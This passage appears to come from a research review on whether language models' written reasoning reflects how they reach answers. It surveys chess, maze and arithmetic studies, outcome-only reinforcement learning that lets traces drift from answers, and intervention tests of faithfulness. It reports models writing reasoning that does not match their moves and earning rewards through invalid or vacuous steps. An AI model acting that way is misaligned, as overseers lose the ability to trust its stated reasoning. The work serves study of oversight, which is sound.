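Participants found the R1 traces the least interpretable and the most tiring to read, although the models trained on them were the most accurate. The paper recommends treating training data and explanations for users as separate problems, and this result supports that recommendation.

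The survey's two "faithfulness" questions ask whether the reasoning has gaps and whether it agrees with the context. Participants could judge only the text, not what the model had computed. They gave the rule-generated traces 4.86 out of 5 for explaining the model's conclusion, yet the smaller student models trained on such traces often wrote a correct trace and then gave an answer that the scoring counted as wrong. A clear trace can easily mislead readers about how the model reached its answer.

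### One chess engine, several kinds of trace

If provenance itself mattered much, data from the same source should have similar effects. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, found the opposite in chess. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on several types of data and then applied reinforcement learning with rewards for good answers. Much of the data came from Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any person:

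- Best moves consist of a single move for each position, such as "f4g2", which moves a piece from f4 to g2.
- Engine lines continue for four to six moves, counting both players' moves, and end with the change in Stockfish's evaluation in hundredths of a pawn.
- Verbalized searches describe in English how a program considers candidate moves and replies, drops the bad ones and picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome. Chess programmers call this method alpha-beta search.
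- Guided explanations come from language models that received a Stockfish line and had to explain why its first move was good or bad.
- Filtered reasoning comes from Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that solved the chess tasks itself. The researchers kept only the outputs with good answers.

Each experiment used 15 million tokens for fine-tuning and about 8,000 problems for reinforcement learning. The table shows how well the final models chose a move when given no list of options. A rank of 1 means the model chose the best legal move, and 0 means it chose the worst.

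| Type of data | Share of legal moves | Average rank of legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| best moves | 93% | 0.71 |
| engine lines | 85% | 0.63 |
| filtered reasoning | 73% | 0.60 |
| guided explanations | 71% | 0.54 |
| verbalized search | 67% | 0.53 |

Traces derived from Stockfish produced both the best and the worst results, so a trace's source alone is a poor predictor of how well it works. The poor result for verbalized search is particularly surprising, because verbalized search most resembles the solver traces that helped in mazes and Sudoku.

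Dionisopoulos and colleagues attribute it to how much a student can learn from each token. They trained a small model on each dataset and counted the held-out tokens that it then predicted with probability above 0.995. The loss on such a token is at most −log 0.995, or about 0.005, so the model can learn almost nothing more from it. These tokens made up 71 percent of the verbalized searches, compared with 29 percent of the best moves and 24 percent of the engine lines. The searches use stock phrases that the model soon memorized, and only the tokens between those phrases involve chess. Some of these chess tokens are hard to predict only because the program picked a phrase or a candidate move at random.

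Predictability cannot be the whole explanation. The guided explanations had the fewest predictable tokens, 10 percent, and still did badly. The researchers had expected them to do better than the filtered reasoning, and they acknowledge that their measures are incomplete. The verbalized searches also leave out the hardest part of the work, which is calculating the score for each position. Stockfish does that, and the text gives only the result. A student has to produce the score in one pass through its layers, much as the Sudoku networks had to eliminate digits without written steps.

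The harm was also narrower than the paper's summary suggests. Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on verbalized search chose moves about as well as the one trained on filtered reasoning. Afterwards, it was worse at choosing moves but better at listing the legal moves of a given piece.

The chess results also limit the case for training on familiar text. Before fine-tuning, the small model could easily predict almost none of the tokens in the best moves or engine lines, yet it learned most from these data. Familiar wording probably helps when a student model already has most of the skills it needs, as with school mathematics, but the least familiar data may be the most useful when it has to acquire a skill.

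### Reasoning that no longer matched the move

Dionisopoulos and colleagues then scaled up the two most successful approaches. They fine-tuned one student on 60 million tokens of mostly best moves and another on 60 million tokens of mostly engine lines, each with smaller amounts of the other data, and used twice as many problems for reinforcement learning. Both became strong, with average ranks of 0.82 and 0.75. But the best-move student often wrote about one set of moves and played another. In one example, it discussed moving the king to f2 and activating the rooks, then played b2b3, which it had not mentioned. The student trained on engine lines mostly played moves that fitted its reasoning.

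The researchers suggest that the best-move student had learned to choose a good move immediately but was poor at explaining its reasons. Reinforcement learning rewarded the move whatever the text said, so the text did not have to match the move. They think the other student learned from engine lines how positions develop and how good they are, and could then use this in its written reasoning.

An engine line begins with the best move, so a student model trained on engine lines practices choosing a move at once and writing the continuation afterwards. It also practices writing down what follows from a move, which could make its later reasoning agree with its answer even if it still chooses the move before it starts to write.

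The scoring method cannot rule this out. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated from 1 to 10 how well the reasoning matched the final move in 400 positions. Its ratings correlated moderately with those of two human experts (0.68 and 0.43). A low rating is good evidence that the text doesn't describe how the model being tested chose its move, but a high rating shows only that the text and the move agree. The researchers did not change the reasoning to see whether the move changed too, so they measured consistency, which is weaker than faithfulness.

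The advantage of engine lines may also depend on the scale of training. The judge gave two other ratings, for how effective and how efficient the reasoning was. During reinforcement learning, the average of all three ratings fell from 5.0 to 2.2 for the large best-move run but rose from 4.9 to 5.1 for the large engine-line run. In the two smaller engine-line runs, it fell from 4.2 to 2.4 and from 4.7 to 3.1. Some of that decline may come from the effectiveness and efficiency ratings, but it makes the contrast between the large runs less secure.

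### Human games with synthetic reasoning

A huge number of human chess games are available, but they record the moves and not the players' reasons for them. Two other studies from 2026 added synthetic reasoning to these games.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained networks with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games from the website Lichess. To make a reasoning trace for a chess puzzle, they had one of these networks continue the game several times and merged the continuations into a tree. The trace lists the tree's moves branch by branch, then the correct solution, with no other text. The network that chose the moves had learned from people, and a program arranged them, so the traces are hard to assign to a single author. The researchers used this method partly to keep the traces close to what the student model would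 write itself.

Fine-tuning on the solutions alone improved single-attempt accuracy for networks of every size. For larger networks, adding the traces raised the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, especially among hard puzzles. The traces seem to have helped the networks find a wider range of solutions. During later reinforcement learning, the networks became more likely to play the best candidate in their own trace. They may have used the trace to choose a move, but the same pattern could appear if a network included a move in the trace because it was already likely to play it.

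In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) wanted explanations that people could read. Their model, QUEEN, first learned from GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations of positions from Lichess games and puzzles. It then trained on explanations it wrote itself, each combining its analyses of what would happen after the most promising moves in a position. Over seven rounds, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster on Lichess.

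The researchers judged the explanations by the strength of the recommended moves, by success on puzzles that require a full sequence of moves, and by a language model's rating of coherence. A model could do well on all three without using its explanation to choose a move. This is a real possibility for QUEEN because its language model has direct access to the internal activations of Leela, a chess network that plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching or writing anything.

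## What reinforcement learning does to imitated traces

Outcome-only reinforcement learning after imitation rewards an invalid trace as much as a valid one if both lead to the right answer. In one of Valmeekam and colleagues' maze networks, accuracy rose sharply at this stage while the share of correct paths with valid traces fell by almost half. In another network, accuracy and the share with valid traces both stayed high.

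### What an answer-only reward can distinguish

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the earlier problem, in which a is 3, b is 4 more than a, and c is twice b. Only the answer 14 earns a reward.

| Attempts | Trace | Answer | Trace valid? | Reward | GRPO credit per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a = 3, b = a + 4 = 7, c = 2b = 14 | 14 | yes | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | a = 3, b = a + 4 = 8, c = 2b = 14 | 14 | no | 1 | +1 |
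| 1 | a = 3, b = a + 4 = 7, c = 2b = 14 | 15 | yes | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | a = 3, b = a + 4 = 8, c = 2b = 16 | 16 | no | 0 | −1 |

Half the answers are right, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and each right answer gets a credit of +1 and each wrong one −1. The false step "b = a + 4 = 8" gains credit when the model gives the right answer, 14, and a perfect derivation loses credit when the model then answers 15. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out both problems and proposes rewarding the steps of logical arguments as well as the answers.

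The reward isn't neutral between valid and invalid traces on average, though. In the example, three of the four valid traces led to the right answer and only one of the four invalid ones did, so the average credit is +0.5 for valid traces and −0.5 for invalid ones. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a general argument. Let *p* be the share of valid traces, *α* the chance that a valid trace leads to a correct answer, *β* the same chance for an invalid trace, and *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of attempts, the average credit is

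valid traces: (1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*) / *σ*

invalid traces: −*p*(*α* − *β*) / *σ*

If *α* is greater than *β*, valid traces gain on average, and Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes them steadily more common. They expect *β* to fall during training. To test this, they compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using another language model to judge the traces. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a correct answer and a correct trace. By this measure, the trained model did better at every number of attempts they tried, up to 1,024.

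If a model learns the shortcut 2a + 8 and answers 14 whatever it writes, *α* and *β* are equal and the reward no longer favors valid traces. Positive average credit also does not guarantee that valid traces become more common. The same weights produce every output, so an update that makes one successful invalid trace more likely can make many similar ones more likely too.

### The maze networks after GRPO

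After training the networks on 500,000 mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues trained them further with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes of the same type, with 16 attempts per maze. The table shows results on that type of maze. The last two columns are calculated from the first two results.

| Network and checkpoint | Mazes solved | Valid traces among correct paths | Solved after a valid trace, of all mazes | Solved after an invalid trace, of all mazes |
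|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, start | 79.9% | 97.1% | 77.6% | 2.3% |
| Wilson, 70 | 88.9% | 97.9% | 87.0% | 1.9% |
| Wilson, 140 | 89.6% | 98.2% | 88.0% | 1.6% |
| Searchformer-style, start | 56.2% | 81.1% | 45.6% | 10.6% |
| Searchformer-style, 70 | 82.4% | 65.3% | 53.8% | 28.6% |
| Searchformer-style, 140 | 89.1% | 43.4% | 38.7% | 50.4% |

The paper labels the validity figures for the Wilson network as shares of correct paths, but labels those for the other network only "trace validity". The numbers show that the measure is the same. Multiplying accuracy by validity on each of the five test sets and averaging the results gives 32.4 percent at the last checkpoint, close to the 32.8 percent of all outputs in which the paper's error analysis found no error. If the validity figures covered all traces, their average of 48.3 percent should have matched that 32.8 percent.

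The abstract's claim that accuracy rose without any improvement in validity is too strong for the Wilson network, whose entire gain came from mazes it solved after a valid trace. The other network is a clear case of drift. In the first half of training, it solved more mazes both with and without a valid trace. In the second half, the share of mazes it solved with a valid trace fell by 15 points, while the share it solved with an invalid trace rose by 22 points.

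This is hard to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' prediction. Across all five test sets, the Searchformer-style network's valid traces led to a correct path at least 97 percent of the time at every checkpoint. For invalid traces the figure (*β*) was 10 percent at the start, 34 percent at the middle checkpoint and 53 percent at the end. Valid traces were therefore always more likely to lead to a correct path, yet their share of all outputs rose only from 39.7 to 41.8 percent before falling to 32.8. The pooled figures include types of maze that GRPO did not train on, so they are not an exact test of the theorem, but they show *β* clearly rising when it was predicted to fall.

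The kinds of error also changed. Malformed lines fell from 31 to 22 percent of the Searchformer-style network's outputs, while traces that first failed by closing a cell that was not on the open list rose from 18 to 40 percent. The network may have begun to leave out "create" lines, which would make the trace an illegal but still informative summary of the search. Or it may have written searches with little connection to the maze, as the networks trained on swapped traces do. The position of the first error would help to distinguish these explanations, since a swapped trace usually fails on its first line.

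### Why one network drifted and the other did not

GRPO can reinforce only what a network already produces. At the start of GRPO training, the Wilson network solved about 2 percent of mazes after an invalid trace, which left few such successes to reinforce. The Searchformer-style network had more than four times as many of these successes. Its mazes can also have several routes to the goal, so an acceptable answer can more easily follow a faulty search.

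The three networks trained on mixtures of correct and swapped traces began GRPO from different starting points, but the type of maze was the same. Each had first learned from 50,000 Wilson mazes.

| Share of training traces swapped | Mazes solved, before → after GRPO | Valid traces among correct paths, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| half | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
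| three quarters | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

GRPO seems to have strengthened whichever way of solving mazes already worked. Trace validity rose in networks whose successes mostly came with valid traces and fell in those whose successes mostly came with invalid ones. The half-swapped network started with almost the same validity as the Searchformer-style network (81 percent), but it fell only to 74 percent, while the Searchformer-style network fell to 43. The starting share of valid traces therefore can't fully explain the change, and the type of maze or the kind of invalid trace probably matters too. Valmeekam and colleagues report one GRPO run for each network, so some of the difference could also be chance.

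Networks trained only on swapped traces also improved. The Wilson network went from 83.3 to 99.5 percent and the Searchformer-style network from 89.1 to 98.5 percent. Trace validity stayed at zero in both, so there were no valid traces for the reward to reinforce. These gains show that reinforcement learning can improve a method that doesn't rely on a meaningful trace.

### When a task cannot be solved without the steps

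Rewarding only the final answer can also produce valid traces from scratch. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task with two separate chains of points. The model is given a starting point and all the links in arbitrary order, and has to name the last point in the starting point's chain. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this in one step for chains of every length. If the model writes out the steps, a single layer is enough, because it only has to find the next link each time.

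The reward depends only on the final point, so a model could earn it by moving back and forth along the correct chain until it happened to reach the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training instead leads a simplified one-layer transformer to follow the chain link by link, provided that enough training problems start near the end. Without these easy problems, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer. The proof assumes, among other things, that the model writes only points on the chains, which leaves little room for irrelevant steps. The result still shows that drift is not inevitable when there is no shortcut.

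Shortcuts also matter in ordinary language models. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward that depended only on the answer. They cut each trace off at every token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full trace. A small average difference means the model already favoured its answer early in the trace. This difference, which measures how much the answer depends on the trace, fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks.

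The researchers also asked a second model to answer from the trace alone and from the trace together with the question. Agreement between the two answers suggests that the trace contains enough information, and it fell on 17 tasks during reinforcement learning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer directly did about 5 points better than one trained to write a trace first. On the other tasks, the model trained to write a trace did 18 points better. Reinforcement learning thus tended to leave traces unused where the model didn't need them.

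Training the model to imitate traces before reinforcement learning made a large difference. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks with scores close to zero and first trained the model on traces from the stronger model o3-mini, leaving out the answers. With 64 traces, dependence on the trace rose to about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without them. But this initial training is not always enough. The Searchformer-style network drifted even after training on 500,000 correct traces.

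### Rewards for claims that a program can check

An obvious remedy is to reward the steps too. Gupta and Gupta rewarded the order of steps in Zebra puzzles. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded the content of steps in chess, using a method they call verifiable process supervision.

They first fine-tuned language models on 10,000 traces that a program had written from Stockfish's analysis. Each trace covers the engine's top three moves in a fixed format. For each move, it shows whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how the game might continue, which side is better and by how much, and the chance of winning. It ends with a recommendation of the move with the highest chance of winning. Because the format is fixed, a program can extract each claim and check it against the rules of chess or against Stockfish.

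Kim and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles. One version received a reward only for its chosen move, based on a separate network's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. The other also received rewards for seven kinds of claim, with more weight on those the model still got wrong. One of the seven was consistency, meaning that the model plays the move it gave the highest win rate. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B.

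| Measure | Imitation only | Then a reward for the move | Then rewards for the move and the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the best move | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Chosen move had the highest claimed win rate | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Average error in claimed win rates | 31.0 points | 45.2 points | 21.8 points |
| Described captures correctly | 39.9% | 21.5% | 61.5% |
| Different moves analyzed | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

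The move-only reward more than doubled accuracy but made most of the analysis worse. The rewards for claims prevented this without reducing accuracy. Part of the improvement is expected because the evaluation measures the same things that training rewarded.

A missing claim counts as an error of 100 points, so a high average win-rate error can reflect missing claims as well as wrong ones. With the move-only reward, the smaller Qwen3-4B had an average error of 100 points and a consistency of zero, so it had almost certainly stopped stating usable win rates. It still found the best move 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.4 percent with rewards for claims. Kim and colleagues also report that nearly 70 percent of another model's moves contradicted its own analysis. Some of those apparent contradictions may also be missing claims, because that model's average win-rate error was 73 points.

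They repeated the experiment on GSM8K's school arithmetic with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. With a reward for the answer alone, accuracy was 76.0 percent, 65.8 percent of calculations were correct, and 62.1 percent of answers matched the trace's conclusion. With additional rewards for correct arithmetic and matching answers, the figures were 76.3, 90.5 and 88.9 percent. The answer-only reward slightly improved this model's arithmetic, from 63.8 percent correct after imitation, although the abstract says it made the arithmetic worse. In a second model the arithmetic did get worse, falling from 66.9 to 61.8 percent correct.

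Outcome-only training doesn't damage every aspect of a trace. Dionisopoulos and colleagues' chess model drifted after best-move training, but much less after training on engine lines. They found that reinforcement learning reduced false statements in the traces, even though they didn't reward the traces' accuracy.

Rewards for correct steps also have a loophole, because a model can earn them by stating the obvious. After "b = 7", the step "b is greater than 6" is valid but adds nothing. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a logic solver to check that each step follows from the clues and does not already follow from the earlier steps alone. On Zebra puzzles, small models trained this way scored up to 15 points higher than with the best answer-only reward. However, the solver works from the model's own translation of the clues into logic, so if the model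 mistranslates a clue, the solver can accept steps that are wrong for the actual puzzle.

### Are the corrected traces faithful?

As in the earlier chess studies, a trace can agree with the move without being faithful. A model would earn every reward in Kim and colleagues' scheme if it recognized the best move at once, then described three candidates accurately and gave its preferred move the highest win rate.

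The accuracy figures give some reason to suspect that the model does not choose its moves by working through the claims it writes. If it did, much better claims should have led to better moves, but accuracy hardly changed. Qwen3-8B even reached 50.7 percent accuracy when it was rewarded only for its moves and had no Stockfish traces to imitate. In arithmetic, correcting a quarter of all calculations also barely affected the answers. But a model that does work through its steps could produce the same results. It could misjudge every win rate and still rank the moves correctly, and some of the wrong calculations may not have mattered to the answer.

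Kim and colleagues also edited the traces. When they changed the order of the claimed win rates, the model trained with rewards for claims changed its move in 93.6 percent of positions, compared with 41.5 percent for the model trained only on moves. When they replaced the move named in the conclusion, the figures were 83.6 and 57.8 percent. These results are much better evidence than consistency alone, because they show that the final move depends on what the trace says.

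However, this test covers only the link between the trace and the answer. A model that chose its move before writing the trace could still copy the trace's highest-rated move into its answer. Kim and colleagues also report how often the move changed, but not how often the model switched to the move that the edited trace favored. Any disruption of the text might change some moves, so edits to irrelevant details would be a useful control.

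A claim of faithfulness would need further experiments to show where the win rates come from. Researchers could edit the continuation the model wrote for a move, for example so that it loses a queen, and see whether the win rate drops. They could also make the model choose a move before it writes anything, or train a probe to predict its choice from the activations at that point. If the early choice nearly always matched the final one, and editing the continuations didn't change the win rates, the analysis would be an accurate commentary on a move the model had already chosen.

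## Whether the answer depends on the steps the model writes

A model can write the valid trace a = 3, b = a + 4 = 7, c = 2b = 14 without using the 7 to get 14. To find out whether it used the 7, an experimenter has to change part of the trace and see whether the answer changes.

Suppose the experimenter stops the model after the second step, replaces the 7 with an 8 and lets the model continue.

| What the model writes next | Answer | Most likely explanation |
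|---|---|---|
| c = 2b = 16 | 16 | It doubled the written value of b and used the result |
| c = 2b = 14 | 14 | It got 14 without using the written 8 |
| c = 2b = 16 | 14 | It used the 8 in the next step but found the answer another way |
| "Wait, 3 + 4 is 7", then c = 2b = 14 | 14 | It read the 8, rejected it and repaired the trace |
| something unrelated | another number | The edit disrupted it |

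An answer of 16 is good evidence that the answer depends on the written value of b. It doesn't show that the model originally got 7 by adding 4 to the written 3. Testing that would require a separate edit to the first line.

An answer of 14 is harder to interpret. In the fourth row, the model clearly read the step. In the second row, it may normally double the written b but have silently corrected the 8, since "a = 3" and "a + 4" are still there to read. An unchanged answer shows that the model had another way to reach 14, but not that it usually reaches 14 that way.

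Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the 2023 study that also replaced written reasoning with dots. They edited general-purpose models' reasoning or cut it short, and checked whether the answers changed. Much of the newer work uses tasks with exact rules, so researchers can calculate what the answer should be after an edit. Puduppully and colleagues changed the question instead of the trace, which tests how a model selects its steps rather than whether it uses them.

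### Editing a step

The best test on a model trained on solver traces is in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on long multiplication written out by a program. They then took the model's own traces for four-digit problems, replaced one number in each with a random number of the same length, deleted everything after it and let the model finish.

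In one example, the model multiplies 8493 by 7, and the first step, 3 × 7 = 21, leaves a carry of 2. The experimenters changed the carry to 4. The next step should then give 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65, and the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451.

In 7,383 of 9,999 edited traces (74 percent), the model reached the result that the procedure gives from the edited value. Nearly half of the failures, 1,291, were shortcuts. For example, when the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000 and the experimenters changed a carry from 0 to 9, the next digit changed as it should, but the model still gave the product as 7967000. It had apparently copied the number instead of using the digit-by-digit lines. In another 496 cases, a partial product conflicted with the digits written above it, which could be a slip or another sign that the model did not use them.

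The 74 percent includes some easy cases, where the edit changed the product on the last line of the trace and the model only had to copy the new product into its answer.

General-purpose models follow edits less reliably. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them on four tasks in which the written steps fully determine the answer. In one task, the model traces a short Python function and then gives its output. Qwen3-235B's output agreed with its original trace 74 percent of the time. After the experimenters changed one variable's value in the trace, the output agreed with the edited version only 17 percent of the time. Agreement between a trace and an answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer depends on the trace.

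In another task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight criteria true or false and adding up the points. Qwen3-32B was about as consistent after edits (86 percent) as before (85 percent). The models rarely got the correct score with or without the checklist, so they had no good shortcut, whereas with the Python functions they could often work out the output from the code itself.

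The low figure for code probably isn't due to models rejecting false steps. If they were catching mistakes, they should have followed edits that corrected an error more often than edits that introduced one, but they mostly did the opposite. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because only traces that the model got wrong can be corrected, and those are likely to come from harder problems.

### Models that repair the edit

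Models that write long traces often repair them after tampering, as von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). They took 600 competition problems that all nine of their models could solve, interrupted each trace at five points and altered it. Some changes added a false calculation or an invented mathematical fact. Others replaced the latest step with a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of reasoning about another topic. Each model then continued each altered trace eight times. In every model except the smallest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, most of these continuations reached the right answer for nearly every problem.

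The edits clearly affected what the models wrote next, although the answers alone might suggest that the traces did not matter. Normally about 15 percent of sentences in a trace expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. That share jumped right after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovery also made the traces longer. QwQ-32B's traces were 16 percent longer than the originals when the edit was a false step and 167 percent longer when it was a Wikipedia paragraph.

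The most consistent damage came from having another language model reword the trace up to the interruption, which was meant to add no errors. Expressions of doubt fell to about half their normal rate, and accuracy dropped more than it did after false statements. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. In a separate test on logic problems, they added "Wait" after each edit. When the edit was an unrelated line of reasoning early in the trace, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems with mostly correct continuations by about 20 percentage points.

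A network trained only on correct solver traces has never seen a mistake corrected, so it is less likely to write out a correction. This makes an unchanged answer somewhat easier to interpret in small networks, although the network could still correct the value without writing the correction down.

### Cutting the trace short

Another test cuts the trace short and makes the model answer immediately. If the model is stopped right after b = 7 and gives 14, it may have already computed the answer, or it may have done the last doubling when it was made to answer. A correct answer shows that the model can do without the remaining steps, but it may still use them when it writes the full trace. A wrong answer may only mean that the model has never had to answer so early, which is a real concern for networks trained on complete traces.

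Yu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing the same model at different stages of reinforcement learning. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) instead removed selected paragraphs from three models' traces in a board game. Removing the paragraphs that confirmed the final decision changed the models' move in at most 2.1 percent of turns. Those paragraphs mostly reported a choice that the earlier text or the board had already settled. The paper concludes that the traces influence the move, but not through deep search.

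Researchers can also leave the text in place and stop the model from reading part of it. Dalton (2026) did this in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, using Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from three successive stages of training: imitation, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning. Dalton had the model write out additions, blocked its attention to one short span at a time, and measured how much its predictions for later steps or the answer changed.

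Blocking spans that apply a carry or split up a number had more effect in the two later versions than in the first. Blocking headings and restatements of the problem had little effect in any version. The later versions therefore seem to make more use of the arithmetic they write. However, the measure counts any change in the predictions, including changes that do not follow from the rules of addition.

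### Replacing steps with filler

Replacing steps with filler keeps the trace's length but removes their content. In the example, dots would replace the lines for b and c. If the model still answered 14, it did not need to write those values. If it failed, it might have needed them, or the dots might have been too unlike its training data. Training the model on filler, as Pfau and colleagues did, rules out the second explanation but also changes the model.

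*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) shows how much the choice of filler matters. Kshirsagar fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on chess positions with moves and facts checked by Stockfish. Further training then replaced the written explanations, section by section, with "latent thoughts", vectors that the model feeds back into itself without turning them into words. After reinforcement learning, 61 percent of the model's moves were legal.

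Replacing every thought with one fixed vector, or with random noise of similar size, made no measurable difference. Removing the thoughts made the model slightly worse. But with vectors of zeros in their place, only 9 percent of its moves were legal. The zeros themselves must have disrupted the model, rather than the loss of the thoughts' content, because it did just as well with the other meaningless vectors. This experiment concerns unwritten thoughts in a weak player, but a test on written steps could give a misleading result for the same reason, so it should use more than one kind of filler.

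Dalton tried a less drastic replacement, giving each version of Olmo-3 the addition traces written by the others and asking for the answer. All three versions did better with traces from the version trained by reinforcement learning, and given the same traces, they did about equally well. Reinforcement learning had improved the traces the model wrote, but not how well it used a finished one. However, an addition trace usually contains the sum, so the models may have only needed to copy it.

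### Steering the activations

In steering, the experimenter leaves the text alone and changes the activations, usually by adding a vector meant to represent some quantity. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues tried this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (October 2026), using a model with 3 million parameters that learned a six-number version of Countdown from the traces of a modified A* search. For the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, a sample trace tries 6 × 75 = 450, marks a return to the starting numbers, and then finds 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. The model's final expression was correct on 71 percent of test problems.

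Probes could predict from the model's activations whether a trace would end in a correct answer. Near the end of the trace, a probe scored a random successful trace above a random failed one about 94 percent of the time. By then, the text often shows whether the search has reached the target, so the early predictions are more interesting. They were less accurate but still well above chance.

The researchers then steered the activations towards "correct", using directions from the probes and from two other methods. No method helped consistently. In the main comparison, steering corrected at most 5 of 256 answers. Of the two settings that corrected 5, one also made 3 correct answers wrong and the other made 4 wrong.

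A probe can find information in a network even when that information can't be used to steer it. The experiment doesn't test whether the answer depends on the written steps, because steering the network towards correctness doesn't specify which number should change or what the new answer should be.

The researchers also labeled each position by whether the target was still reachable. The paper's example of a dead end is wrong, because after 6 × 75 = 450, the remaining numbers still allow 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. This casts some doubt on the labels but does not affect the 94 percent figure, which concerns final answers.

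Dalton tried to change the carry in an addition. Probes could read the carries from Olmo-3's activations, but swapping a carry between two problems rarely produced the predicted sum. The better of two swapping methods produced it in 12.5 percent of 64 test pairs for the version trained by reinforcement learning and 1.6 percent for the version trained only by imitation. The other method, ordinary activation patching, never produced it. The model may store carries in a more complicated way, or Dalton may have edited the wrong places. The numbers to be added also remained in the text, so the model could have worked out the carry again from them.

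In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) succeeded in steering models with 7 billion parameters when they trained the models to write the current state after every move of a puzzle. One of their two puzzles is equivalent to turning and flipping a square. The model has to keep track of the order of the moves, because a quarter turn followed by a flip leaves the square half a turn away from where the reverse order would.

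Shih and colleagues left the written state unchanged but edited the activations at that point to represent the square half a turn further round. The model then applied the next move to the altered state instead of the written one in 91 percent of cases, and in 80 percent for the second puzzle, which has different rules. Edits of the same kind in unrelated directions had this effect about 2 percent of the time. When the researchers also changed the next move, the result usually changed to match, so the edit had not simply inserted an answer.

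The model therefore carries out the next step on a stored state, as its trace describes. This evidence is stronger than that from patching the Sudoku network, where Kniazev and Fijalkow showed that an edit suppressed a move but not that it produced a specific new one. It also shows that the next step uses the activations at a written token, which normally match the text but can differ from it.

### Guessing the move from a chess explanation

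*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, September 2026) tests, without altering the model, whether an explanation contains enough information to identify the move it supports. Language models chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova then removed explicit mentions of the move and had another model guess it from the board and the remaining text. The table shows how often two guessing models found the move on 50 of the puzzles.

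| What the guessing model saw | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| the board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| the board and the explanation without the move | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| the board and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| the board and the full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Once the move was removed, the explanations added almost nothing. Parfenova also reports that GPT-4.1-mini recovered 38 to 40 percent of moves on the full set, but that model had also written the explanations. It might have picked the same moves from the board alone, and there is no board-only test to rule this out.

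Irrelevant text can sway a model's choice of move. In a further test, Qwen2.5-32B ranked all the legal moves in 50 positions. The correct move was in its top three in 42 percent of positions, and a short explanation from another puzzle lowered that share to 26 percent.

Parfenova describes the guessing test as an indirect measure of faithfulness, and it can make an explanation look less or more faithful than it is. "This activates the king" might be the real reason for a move but also fit several other moves, while a precise explanation might come from a model that had already chosen its move. The models that read the explanations were also mostly different from the ones that wrote them. Kim and colleagues' edits to chess traces are more informative because the model that wrote the analysis then had to choose a move based on the edited version.

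### When some of the work must pass through the text

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the answer to depend on the written steps. If a problem needs more sequential steps than a model can perform in one pass through its layers, the model has to write down some intermediate results to solve it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

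The model can be treated as a circuit of simple operations, each on at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Operations that can run in parallel do not each add to the depth, so adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that does not pass through anything a person can interpret, such as a written token. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit rules out gigantic lookup tables, which could make any function look shallow.

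An ordinary transformer starts each pass from tokens alone, so its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass, however long the trace. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that this depth is at most 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B and at most 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B.

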